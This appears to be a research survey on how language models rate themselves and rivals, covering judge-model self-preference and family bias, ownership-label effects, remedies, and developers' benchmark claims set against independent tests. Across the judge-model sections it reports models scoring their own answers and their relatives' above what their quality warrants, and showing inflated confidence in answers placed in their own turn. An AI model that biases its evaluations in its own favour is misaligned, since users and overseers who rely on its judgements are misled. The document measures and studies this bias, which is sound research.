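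The researchers therefore had the models estimate salaries that could be checked against United States government records. The models overestimated the salaries of AI jobs by 11.0% and those of closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. They then swapped the job titles within matched pairs, leaving the location, industry and other details unchanged. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI courses award, by 28% more than for similar computing courses.

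All 11 models erred in AI's favour on both the salaries and the courses. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest two possible causes, enthusiastic writing about AI in the training text and instructions presenting the model as an AI assistant, but they tested neither.

Unlike self-preference, a bias that favours all AI systems equally cancels out when a chatbot compares itself with a competitor. But if a programmer asked whether to give a job to the chatbot or to a colleague, the bias would favour the chatbot. A chatbot with this bias might therefore rank two AI systems correctly and still recommend an AI system for a job that a person would do better.

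### Asking chatbots to rank each other

No controlled study appears to have asked models to rank named systems by ability and then compared the rankings with test results. The nearest equivalents measure bias, such as Anthropic's benchmark of "self-preferential bias" in 16 models. It reports how often a Claude model, acting as evaluator, scores the behaviour at 7 out of 10 or higher. A model could do well on such a benchmark by refusing to favour any system, even if it couldn't tell which was best.

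The remaining evidence comes from informal polls. For *Model Behavior*, Tom Williams of the marketing firm Catchy Agency asked nine models to score themselves and each other, then compared the results with six months of public comments, drawn from more than 12 million mentions. On average, the models rated themselves 2.4 points higher than the public did on a 10-point scale. GPT gave itself 9 for creativity, against 5 from the public, and DeepSeek gave itself 8 for honesty, against 2.

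Public opinion is a poor standard of accuracy. People who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, and those with complaints may be more likely to post. Posts may also concern older versions, the price or the company. Neither a model nor the public has a fixed definition of 9 out of 10 for creativity, so the gap might only mean that they use the scale differently. The programmer's test is simpler to define because a program either passes its checks or doesn't.

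Even if the public scores were correct, an average gap of 2.4 points wouldn't show that the models had ranked themselves wrongly. If every model overrated itself by 2.4 points, sorting them by their own scores would still give the right order. A model would show self-preference only if it overrated itself more than it overrated the others.

In *Asking AI assistants to evaluate each other*, Cristian Pique gave six assistants the same prompt once, and he says the result is not a scientific benchmark. He told each assistant that it was an independent evaluator and should judge the latest version of all six. An assistant without a search tool can't know what the latest versions are. GPT-4o and Gemini responded strongly to a single line about their identity, so the assigned role might also weaken self-preference, and the answers may differ from those an ordinary user would get.

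The AI vendor Opper has published similar votes, in which models don't always choose their own maker's product. Asked for the best AI overall, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose ChatGPT over DeepSeek. In another vote, GPT-4o Mini chose ChatGPT, while Sonar Pro, which cited comparisons from the web, declined to choose any of the three options. DeepSeek's vote might reflect an honest assessment or just ChatGPT's fame, and one vote isn't enough to tell which.

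## How models score their own answers against those of other models

A programmer can compare a chatbot with a competitor by giving both the same task and pasting the two programs into a conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot can then examine the competitor's work instead of relying on older text about the competitor. Researchers and companies do this on a large scale because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. A *judge model* is a language model that scores or ranks models' answers, sometimes including its own.

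The judge receives a question, one or more answers, and instructions about what makes an answer good. It may score each answer, choose the better of two, or rank a list. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had judges choose between two answers by replying "A" or "B", and where possible recorded the probability that the judge gave each letter. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. An answer's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

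When a model ranks a list of answers that includes its own, it is also comparing itself with its rivals. Putting its own answer first of eight, for example, implies that the other seven are worse. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It matters most where one company's models do much of the judging. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarking.

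### Separating bias from quality

The simplest measure of self-preference is the raw gap:

raw gap = judge's score for its own answers − judge's score for other models' answers.

A model that writes better answers than its rivals will show a large raw gap even if it judges perfectly fairly. Chen and colleagues make the problem explicit with a standard model of paired comparisons. Let *δ* be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and *b* the judge's bias towards its own answer. The probability that the judge picks its own answer is then

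*σ*(*δ* + *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function *σ* turns any number *x* into a probability and equals one half when *x* is 0. A high win rate could come from a large *δ* or a large *b*, and the raw gap doesn't show which.

Chen and colleagues' DBG score compares the judge with a "gold" standard, the combined verdict of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3):

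DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers.

When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 93.0% of the wins and Llama 7.0%, a raw gap of 86 points. Almost all of that gap came from QwQ's better answers. The gold judges gave QwQ 92.4% of the wins, so its DBG score was only 0.6 points, or three verdicts in a sample of 500. Even Llama, judging the same answers, gave QwQ 87.6%.

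A DBG score this small is indistinguishable from zero because the gold standard is imperfect. People also judged 100 of the answer pairs, and the gold verdicts agreed with theirs on 74, with overall win rates that differed by 3 points. The score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. A bias that raises a judge's win rate from 50% to 62% against an equal rival would raise it only from 92.4% to 95.2% against a rival as weak as Llama was here.

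Chen and colleagues found much less bias in larger models. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. But a very small model may be unable to judge at all, and a judge that picks winners at random can have a high score without favoring its own answers. It would give its own answers half of the wins, so if they deserved only 10%, its DBG score would be 40 points.

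### How much of the bias survives a control

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made prominent the idea that models favour their own work because they recognise it. Using summaries of news articles, the study found a correlation between how well models recognised their own text and how strongly they preferred it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated this study and three others, including Chen and colleagues', with a control for bad judging.

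They looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that also deserved to lose, and asked again:

excess = probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for another model's losing answer.

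A judge that chooses at random has an excess of zero, because it votes for either losing answer half the time. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a negative bias.

The table gives some of the results. AlpacaEval is a set of general requests, and MMLU is the set of exam questions used in several earlier experiments.

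| Judge | Material | Votes for its own losing answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model did choose as if at random. Among the Qwen models on AlpacaEval, the excess then grew with size, the opposite of what the DBG scores suggest. The two findings are compatible because larger models are better judges overall, but a larger share of their remaining errors is in their own favour. The 32-billion-parameter model wrongly voted for its own answer less often than the 7-billion-parameter model did, but the excess made up about half of those votes, compared with about an eighth for the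 smaller model.

The original effect disappeared on the news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' losing summaries.

The control may remove some real bias along with the noise. Roytburg and colleagues chose replacement answers by outcome, so a replacement could come from a model in the same family as the judge. If judges also favour models from their own family, as later experiments suggest, part of that preference would cancel out. Some of the largest remaining effects are also based on few questions, such as 50 for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU.

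### The same answer before eight judges

Another way to remove differences in quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues did this in September 2026 with 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Eight models from four families each answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. Their main measure is

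Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

Rank 1 is best, so a positive bias means that a model ranks its own answer higher than the other models do. The average bias was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26) and was positive for all eight models.

The ranks in the table are calculated from each model's average rank and its win rate against the other answers. The published bias also corrects for the order of presentation, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the two ranks. The last column compares the score out of 5 that a model gave its own answers with the scores from the other judges.

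| Model | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.67 | 1.74 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.65 | 1.44 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.07 | 2.84 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.61 | 5.89 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.02 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.47 | 3.81 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
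| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.03 | 6.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked itself first or second, while the other judges ranked it near the middle. Claude Opus 5 had a much smaller bias, but the other judges rated it so highly that it could move itself up only about one place, and it moved up by nearly that much. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, presumably because it gave low scores to every model. Both Qwen models ranked themselves low, roughly in line with their standing, though they still rated themselves more favourably than the other judges did.

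Answer Rank Bias measures disagreement with other judges, and a judge that disagrees could be right. Physicians are still reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know which judges were correct. But the judges can't all be right about their own answers. If each question's eight answers have a true order, their true ranks average 4.5, but the models gave their own answers an average rank of 3.43. Whatever the physicians decide, the models therefore ranked their own answers about 1.07 places too high on average. Most of the remaining 0.15 places of Answer Rank Bias arises because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes its rivals' answers down.

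Random judging also can't be the main explanation, because random rankings would average 4.5. The medical study's results may differ from those of Roytburg and colleagues because it used much more capable models.

The bias was smaller when models judged longer work. In 200 simulated consultations, each model played the physician and then ranked all eight conversations. The bias averaged 0.53 to 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations grew from two turns to eight.

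*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found the same direction of bias in multimodal models, which process images as well as text. In the study, 12 models captioned 4,500 images and scored their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. The researchers put each judge's average scores on a common scale to adjust for strict and lenient judges. They then rescaled the scores each model's captions had received, so that a positive value means a judge was more generous to that model than judges usually were. All 12 models had positive values for their own captions.

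InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-preference, at 3.02 standard deviations, close to the maximum possible with 12 judges. This figure shows how unusual the model's rating of its own captions was compared with the other judges' ratings, but not how much higher it was. If the other eleven judges all gave a set of captions 0.70 and the model that wrote them gave them 0.71, the result would be just as extreme.

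### Favouring relatives

If models favour others from the same family, using a different version of a model to judge its answers won't remove the bias. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But that average includes each model's judgement of its own answers, so it doesn't show whether models favour other models in their family.

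Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two by never letting a model judge its own text. They collected 9,312 verdicts on pairs of answers, using two sizes of model from each of four older families. The obvious measure of bias is how much more often a judge picks its own family's answers than those of other families. This measure mostly reflected quality, and its correlation with the families' estimated ability was 0.95. It gave Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi none (−0.4).

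They then held the answers fixed, as in the medical study. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore had a bias of 7.6 points, which the obvious measure had exaggerated for Qwen and hidden for Yi. The average over all four families was 6.7 points. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect, although the human annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

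Not all judge models favour their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison on smaller models' outputs. Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

### Style, training and ownership

Judges may favour their own text because they recognise it, but the evidence for this is weak. In the authorship tests described earlier, models could barely pick out their own writing. In the medical study, the bias fell slightly when the writer of every answer was named, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions.

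Familiarity is a more plausible cause, and a judge can prefer familiar text without recognizing which model wrote it. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges gave a typical word fragment in their own family's answers a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't establish that familiarity is the cause, because something else might make a text both more predictable to a judge and better by that judge's standards.

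Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting largely preserved the content, so style seems to explain much of what the DBG score measures.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models choose from sentences that somebody else had written. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences. The models then rated the selections on a 7-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After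 the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

Chae and colleagues treat this result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because the models had characteristic tastes and should have found their own selections the most familiar. However, every selection used the same prewritten sentences, which removed any differences in wording. The same result would therefore be expected if judges respond to familiar wording.

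Shared training could give models similar wording and similar ideas of a good answer. Chen and colleagues found that training two models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Koyama and colleagues found that models in some families favoured each other, and suggest that reused components and overlapping training data explain this. If a model learned to write and judge answers from the same examples, it would tend to approve of its own work even if it didn't favour answers for being its own. It would still be a poor choice for comparing itself with a rival trained to a different standard.

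Telling a judge that work is its own has a separate effect that doesn't depend on the text. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher under the first label, whoever had made it. Most judges both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another's, but Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first and GPT-5.5 only the second. In a follow-up with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered its feasibility rating.

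A chat format marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant, so it can signal ownership of an answer without any label. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* placed the same answer in either a user message or an assistant message and asked six open models how confident they were that it was right. On MMLU, average confidence was 15.8 to 26.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant message, depending on how the researchers asked. The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" comes from the largest difference. With GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

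In this experiment, the researchers inserted every possible answer to each multiple-choice question, so an answer counted as the model's "own" only because of its position in the conversation. A model's confidence in the four answers should total 100%, but it totalled 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's position and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's. Models therefore overrated answers in both positions, but much more when the answers appeared to be their own.

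The ownership effect is compatible with the medical study, in which naming the writers slightly reduced the bias, because the labels differed. "Your own" directly identifies the judge's answer, whereas "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge recognises the name as its own. The experiments on model names showed that models often can't do this unless their instructions include the name.

### Which remedies work

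Hiding the writers' names is easy but does little about self-preference, since the average bias in the medical study was 1.22 places with the names hidden. There is better evidence for removing signs that a model wrote the answer it is checking. Pasting the answer into a new user message reduced overconfidence in all six open models and in GPT-5.2. This won't help with most comparisons of two systems, because both answers are normally in the user's message already.

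Giving judges a rubric, or list of criteria, has not removed the bias. When Ansari and colleagues left out their five criteria on 100 of the questions, they measured a bias of 1.26 places, about the same as with the criteria. They also cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) as finding that self-preference persists even when every criterion is an objective yes-or-no question. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, asking judges to reason before voting had inconsistent effects, and the Qwen models' self-preference appeared to increase.

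Koyama and colleagues gave the judging models about ten human-written captions for each image as references to compare answers with, and all 12 models still favoured their own captions. An image can have many acceptable captions. References may help more when a question has one correct answer, but none of these studies tested that.

Reversing the order of the answers addresses a different and sometimes larger problem, the advantage of coming first. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the order changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Counting these cases as ties removes that advantage but also hides any family preference in them, so the measured 6.7 points could understate it.

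Using a panel of judges from different model families is the best-supported way to reduce self-preference. Koyama and colleagues combined several judges' scores and report that the panel was less biased and still evaluated answers well. But the choice of judges matters. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the candidates, compared with a panel of one judge from each of the four families.

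A panel can also exclude each judge's vote on its own answers. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fourth when all votes count, averaging 4.30 to Claude Sonnet 5's 4.39 (lower is better). Excluding self-votes puts Sonnet ahead, at 4.47 to Sol's 4.67. Sol would still benefit from any favouritism by its sibling Terra.

Adding judges doesn't correct a bias they all share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, though some of the extra length may have been useful detail. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judge models' ratings of a model's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human raters. It also found that the judges' ratings of models' behaviour agreed with the models' self-descriptions in a way that human ratings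 of the same responses did not. Agreement between a model's self-assessment and a panel of other models is therefore weak evidence that the self-assessment is right.

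## Developers' reported scores compared with outside tests

When a programmer asks a chatbot with a search tool how it compares with a competitor, the chatbot will often find benchmark results that its own maker published. A model that gives itself an 80% chance of fixing a bug is predicting, usually with little information, whereas a company that reports a score of 80% has run the test and counted the results. The company knows much more, but it also has a product to sell and decides what to publish. We therefore can't infer much from models' overconfidence about whether their makers exaggerate.

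A published score can mislead because the company chose tests that suit its model, tested a version that customers don't get, or reported a wrong score. Repeating the same test on the same version would reveal only the last of these problems.

### Three estimates of DeepSeek's lag

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with five rivals on 22 benchmarks. The model did slightly worse on reasoning tests than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek inferred that it was about 3 to 6 months behind the leading models. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* calls this self-assessment candid and unusual for a model release.

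The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested V4 Pro the same month. CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at about 8 months, because V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was then about 8 months old. It also found that the scores DeepSeek chose to report put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were only about 2 months old. DeepSeek's written claim was therefore more modest than CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores. The claim covered only reasoning, while CAISI's 8-month estimate covers five domains, so the two aren't directly comparable.

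The table shows CAISI's results, as the percentage of tasks solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
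| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of them. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used tasks from it that the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish.

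CAISI's results give no sign that DeepSeek reported false scores. CAISI repeated the GPQA-Diamond test, a set of difficult science questions, to check that it was running V4 Pro properly, and got 90% against DeepSeek's reported 90.1%. The two differ more on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its prompts, software and computing budget differ. Opus 4.6's scores differed less, with 80.8% in DeepSeek's report and 79% in CAISI's test, so V4 Pro's performance may depend more on the set-up.

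The case that DeepSeek tested selectively is stronger, although the company did publish unfavourable results. Its report gives scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks, and Opus scores higher on 13. That comparison omits seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of those seven (FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests), so the omissions didn't always make V4 Pro look better.

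The whole gap between Opus and V4 Pro in CAISI's tests comes from the hacking challenges, PortBench, and ARC-AGI-2. On those, Opus averages 56% and V4 Pro 41%. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 87.2%. These results fit two explanations. DeepSeek may have developed V4 Pro with familiar public benchmarks in mind, and the model may do less well on unfamiliar work. Or V4 Pro may really be worse at hacking, porting software, and abstract puzzles, whoever sets the test.

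DeepSeek also designed tests around its own customers. Human raters compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks without knowing which model had done the work. V4 Pro won or tied 63% of the comparisons (its "non-loss rate"), and Opus won the other 37%. The result could be useful for Chinese office work, but it is a poor guide for choosing a coding assistant.

### Turning test scores into months

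To combine such different tests, CAISI used a method based on *item response theory*, which comes from the design of exams for people. If one student takes a hard paper and another an easy one, their percentages aren't comparable. The theory gets around this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treated the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. In the simple version it chose, a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

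*p* = *σ*(*θ* − *δ*),

where *σ* is the same function that turned differences in quality into win rates in the study of judge models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are *e*^(*θ* − *δ*), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

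odds for model 1 ÷ odds for model 2 = *e*^(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂).

CAISI scaled its ability scores so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, which is close to the scale for chess ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task (3^(460/200)). Where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should have about 93%, and where V4 Pro has 10%, GPT-5.5 should have about 58%. Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds.

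The factor of 12.5 applies to single tasks, and averaging tasks of different difficulty shrinks it, so the gaps in the table look smaller. On the hacking challenges, 71% against 32% is only about five times the odds. If V4 Pro's chances on three tasks were 2%, 50% and 98%, GPT-5.5's would be about 20%, 93% and 99.8%. The averages would be 50% and 71%, which differ by a factor of only 2.4 in odds, because both models would almost always succeed on the easiest task.

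CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, and Opus 4.6 scored 999 about six months later, the leading US models were gaining roughly 33 points a month, so the margin is equivalent to less than a month of progress. The choice of tests matters much more, because the estimated lag is 2 months or 8 depending on which tests are used.

A single ability score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, and the formula implies that it should therefore be ahead on every kind of task, but Opus is behind on four of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro's overall score therefore depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. With that weighting, V4 Pro's average across the nine benchmarks is 7.7 points below Opus's. If all nine count equally, the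 gap is 4.8 points, because the three mathematics contests then outweigh the single set of hacking challenges.

### Can a US agency judge a Chinese rival fairly?

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also enforces the rules on exporting advanced chips to China. A large gap is politically useful to the US government. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), a collection of comments from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Chris McGuire argues that V4's shortcomings show the export controls are working.

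CAISI's main defence against this suspicion is that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. It could still have chosen subjects in which Chinese models were already known to be weak. When CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, the model scored 40% on the Cybench hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5, but was slightly ahead on one of two mathematics contests. CAISI therefore probably expected a wide gap in cyber skills, though it has an obvious reason to test them, because a government cares about hacking whichever country is ahead.

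One of CAISI's charts deserves more suspicion than its 8-month estimate. The chart compares benchmarks that DeepSeek reported with CAISI benchmarks that DeepSeek left out, but from the second group it includes only those on which V4 Pro was behind. It omits the mathematics contests, where V4 Pro did well, whereas the 8-month estimate uses the full set. CAISI also published a result that favours DeepSeek. On five of seven benchmarks, V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model on price.

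PortBench's questions are private, so DeepSeek can't have trained its model on them, but outsiders can't examine them either and have to trust CAISI that they are fair. ARC-AGI-2 partly addresses this problem because the ARC Prize Foundation wrote it, rather than CAISI. V4 Pro trailed Opus by 17 points on that test, about as far as on PortBench.

Some rankings show a smaller gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Under the standard Elo formula used in chess, a 79-point lead means winning about 61% of votes. But this was an earlier DeepSeek model, and voters who like two programs about equally may not be able to tell which one has a bug.

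Other outside assessments were closer to CAISI's. The fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations thought V4 was consistent with existing estimates of a seven-month American lead. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a commentary on the release, described the gap as feeling larger than DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months. Artificial Analysis, a private company that runs its own benchmarks, scored a later version of V4 Pro at 36 in September, when the best models scored 53. These assessments don't confirm the 8-month figure, but they are evidence of a substantial gap from sources outside the US government.

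### Testing one version and releasing another

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a reported score that belonged to a different version of the model. In April 2025, Meta advertised Maverick's high place on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena or Arena. The votes were genuine, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download.

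Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on the leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release. They found that the organisers had an unannounced policy of letting a few companies test versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. The organisers also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the company offered to customers.

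Picking the best of many scores raises the published figure even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each receive a rating that is typically off by 10 points in either direction, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. In the March 2026 ratings, only 22 points separated the top four companies, so a 20-point error could easily change their order. When versions really do differ, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, and the company may deserve some of the extra points, although customers benefit only if they get the version that was rated.

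Testing on the leaderboard also gives a company data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. When they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Even a company that honestly submitted a single model could therefore climb the leaderboard without improving the model as much at other work.

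Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they started the study after noticing that users seemed to see Cohere's model less often than rivals' models. Their interest is a reason to check their estimates of how much data each developer received, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of choosing the best of 27.

### Two sets of scores for the same models

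Companies also publish scores for their rivals, so outsiders can check whether companies score rivals more harshly than themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the company's September release "the new leading model". The table below compares scores Anthropic published at the launch with Artificial Analysis's own runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult command-line tasks. Anthropic's published scores come from ASCII.jp's *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表 40％低コストになり、OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」を一部で上回る*, and the outside score for Opus 5.5 comes from Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche : Claude Opus 5.5 ou GPT-6, lequel est le meilleur ?*.

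| Model | Maker | Published by Anthropic | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 66.4% | 59.6% | +6.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 55.8% | 52.0% | +3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 52.3% | 49.0% | +3.3 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57.9% | 59.1% | −1.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 37.3% | 39.9% | −2.6 points |

Anthropic's score for its main rival, GPT-6 Astra, is close to the outside score, which does not fit well with the idea that companies simply make their rivals look worse. The gap is 1.7 points if we use the slightly later outside score of 59.6% that Journal du Net gives. Anthropic also published tests that Astra won, such as one on scientific work in a terminal, where Astra scored 64.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%.

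All three Claude models score higher in Anthropic's figures than in the outside runs, and both OpenAI models score lower. Artificial Analysis ran each job three times, so chance could shift a score near 60% by about 3.5 points, and a single row is weak evidence. If each difference were an independent coin flip, this exact pattern would occur once in 32 times. But the differences aren't independent, because the same testing software can favour several related models at once, and that may well explain the whole pattern.

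Results were similar on an earlier version of the benchmark, for which OpenAI published the scores. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 84.3% for Claude Mythos 5, while Anthropic's own software produced 88.0% for Mythos 5. Sol's lead is therefore 4.5 points on OpenAI's figures but 0.8 points using each company's figure for its own model.

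Differences this small matter because the leading models are close. In Anthropic's figures, Opus 5.5 beats Astra on Terminal-Bench by 8.5 points, but in the Artificial Analysis figures reported by Journal du Net, they tie. A programmer who read only Anthropic's announcement would probably have misjudged the size of Opus 5.5's lead at terminal work. Artificial Analysis's overall index does support Anthropic's broader claim, with Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Astra 53.

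### When a company's model rates its own work

Anthropic's *R&D Automation Index* combines a company's self-assessment with a model's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work of building AI is done by AI. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

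Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

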